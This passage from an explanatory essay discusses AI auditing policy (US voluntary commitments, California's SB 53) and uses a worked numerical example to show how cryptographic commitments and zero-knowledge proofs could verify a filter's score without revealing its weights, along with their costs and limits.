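In the United States, most of these arrangements rest on voluntary commitments. Several AI companies made one such commitment on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start a month before those standards exist.

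California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to hire any. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one California passed.

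SB 53 lets a developer redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This resembles METR's right to disclose redactions, except that the developer describes its own cuts, while METR could tell readers which of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

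The law also protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside nonprofits such as METR, so an employee who wants legal protection has a reason to go to the government before speaking freely to an evaluator.

Talbert sees a wider split between the European Union, whose AI Act makes systems transparent to regulators, and newer US state laws, which favor explanations for the people a system judges. SB 53 doesn't fully match either approach, because it requires developers to tell the public about their safety work but doesn't require them to give anyone a filter's decision weights. Federal law might change this. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI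 safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), would not require evaluators to be licensed. Licensing is one way a government could impose the kind of independence rules Gyges wants. Mowshowitz thought the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would replace.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

Cryptography can reduce how much the public has to take on trust. An operator first publishes a commitment, a number that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The operator can later give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a score came from those weights and reveals nothing else.

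In an example with small numbers, the messaging service writes its weights in tenths, as 5, 2 and 3. To commit to each weight *w*, it picks a secret random number *r*, calculates 4ʷ × 9ʳ, divides the result by 227 and publishes only the remainder.

| Signal | Secret weight | Secret random number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending rate | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| Newness | 2 | 7 | 129 |
| Copying | 3 | 4 | 181 |

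The 120 does not reveal the 5, because any other weight could also have produced 120 with a different random number. The service can't switch to another weight unless it finds a random number that fits. With a divisor as small as 227, anyone could find one by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method could find one on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

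The secretary's signals, also in tenths, are 6, 2 and 9. The service tells her that her score is 61 out of 100, the same as 0.61 on the original scale. She can combine the three published commitments herself, using her signals as powers:

120⁶ × 129² × 181⁹ leaves a remainder of 48.

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so this 48 is a commitment to her score. Its hidden random number is 3 × 6 + 7 × 2 + 4 × 9 = 68. If the score is really 61, then 4⁶¹ × 9⁶⁸ must also leave a remainder of 48, and it does.

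The service does not have to reveal the 68. Dividing 4⁶¹ out of the 48, in the same remainder arithmetic, leaves 7. The service now needs to prove only that it knows which power of 9 leaves 7:

1. The service picks a new random number, 20, and sends the secretary the remainder of 9²⁰, which is 176.
2. She replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The service calculates 20 + 3 × 68 = 224. Powers of 9 repeat every 113 steps here, so it subtracts 113 and sends 111.
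4. She checks that 9¹¹¹ and 176 × 7³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 213.

She can't work out the 68 from the 111 because she doesn't know the 20. If the service had lied about her score and the numbers were realistically large, it would not know the power it needed and could pass only by guessing her challenge in advance.

The proof hides the weights, but exact scores can still reveal them. Each score gives an equation with three unknown weights, so a spammer with three suitable accounts could solve for all of them. The service could instead prove only that a score had reached 60, which takes a longer proof of the same general kind. A spammer with a hundred accounts could still learn about the weights by seeing which accounts passed, as with any secret rule.

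An operator can also open one commitment and keep the others closed. If the service revealed the 2 and the 7 for newness, anyone could confirm that 4² × 9⁷ leaves a remainder of 129. In the Loomis case, Northpointe could have used this method to show whether the COMPAS formula gave any weight to being male, without publishing the rest of the formula. If the formula instead compared Loomis only with other men, as the state believed, the company would have needed to prove that step separately.

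### The cost of a proof and what it leaves out

An ordinary computer can produce such a proof for a weighted sum of a few signals in a fraction of a second. Proofs for neural networks take far more computation because they have to cover every calculation inside the network. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model about a hundred times smaller.

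For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 filter, Anthropic could easily prove that it had combined the two logits with its published weights. But the secrets worth protecting are in the networks that produce the logits, and proofs about those networks take the most computation. Even if the classifier were as small as GPT-2, each proof would take 25 seconds, so proving a million exchanges a day would require about 290 machines running constantly.

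An operator could prove a random sample instead. It would first commit to all million results, and someone else would then choose 1,000 of them for it to prove. If the operator had secretly used another rule in 1% of cases, the sample would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all of them. If it had done so in only ten cases, the sample would almost certainly miss them, so sampling is better at detecting a general policy than a few special exceptions.

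These proofs don't show that a rule is good or that its inputs are true. A service could commit to weights that flag every new account, then prove that it had applied them. If Rodríguez's COMPAS score had come with a proof, it would have confirmed that the formula was applied correctly, even though a wrong answer to question 19 led to the high score. The secretary's proof also depends on the service having measured her sending rate correctly.

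Audits and proofs therefore work best together. An auditor could inspect the weights behind the three commitments, test them on real accounts and publish the verdict alongside the numbers 120, 129 and 181. Anyone could then check, even months after the audit, that the service was still using the approved weights. The public would still have to trust the auditor that the weights were sensible and the measurements accurate.
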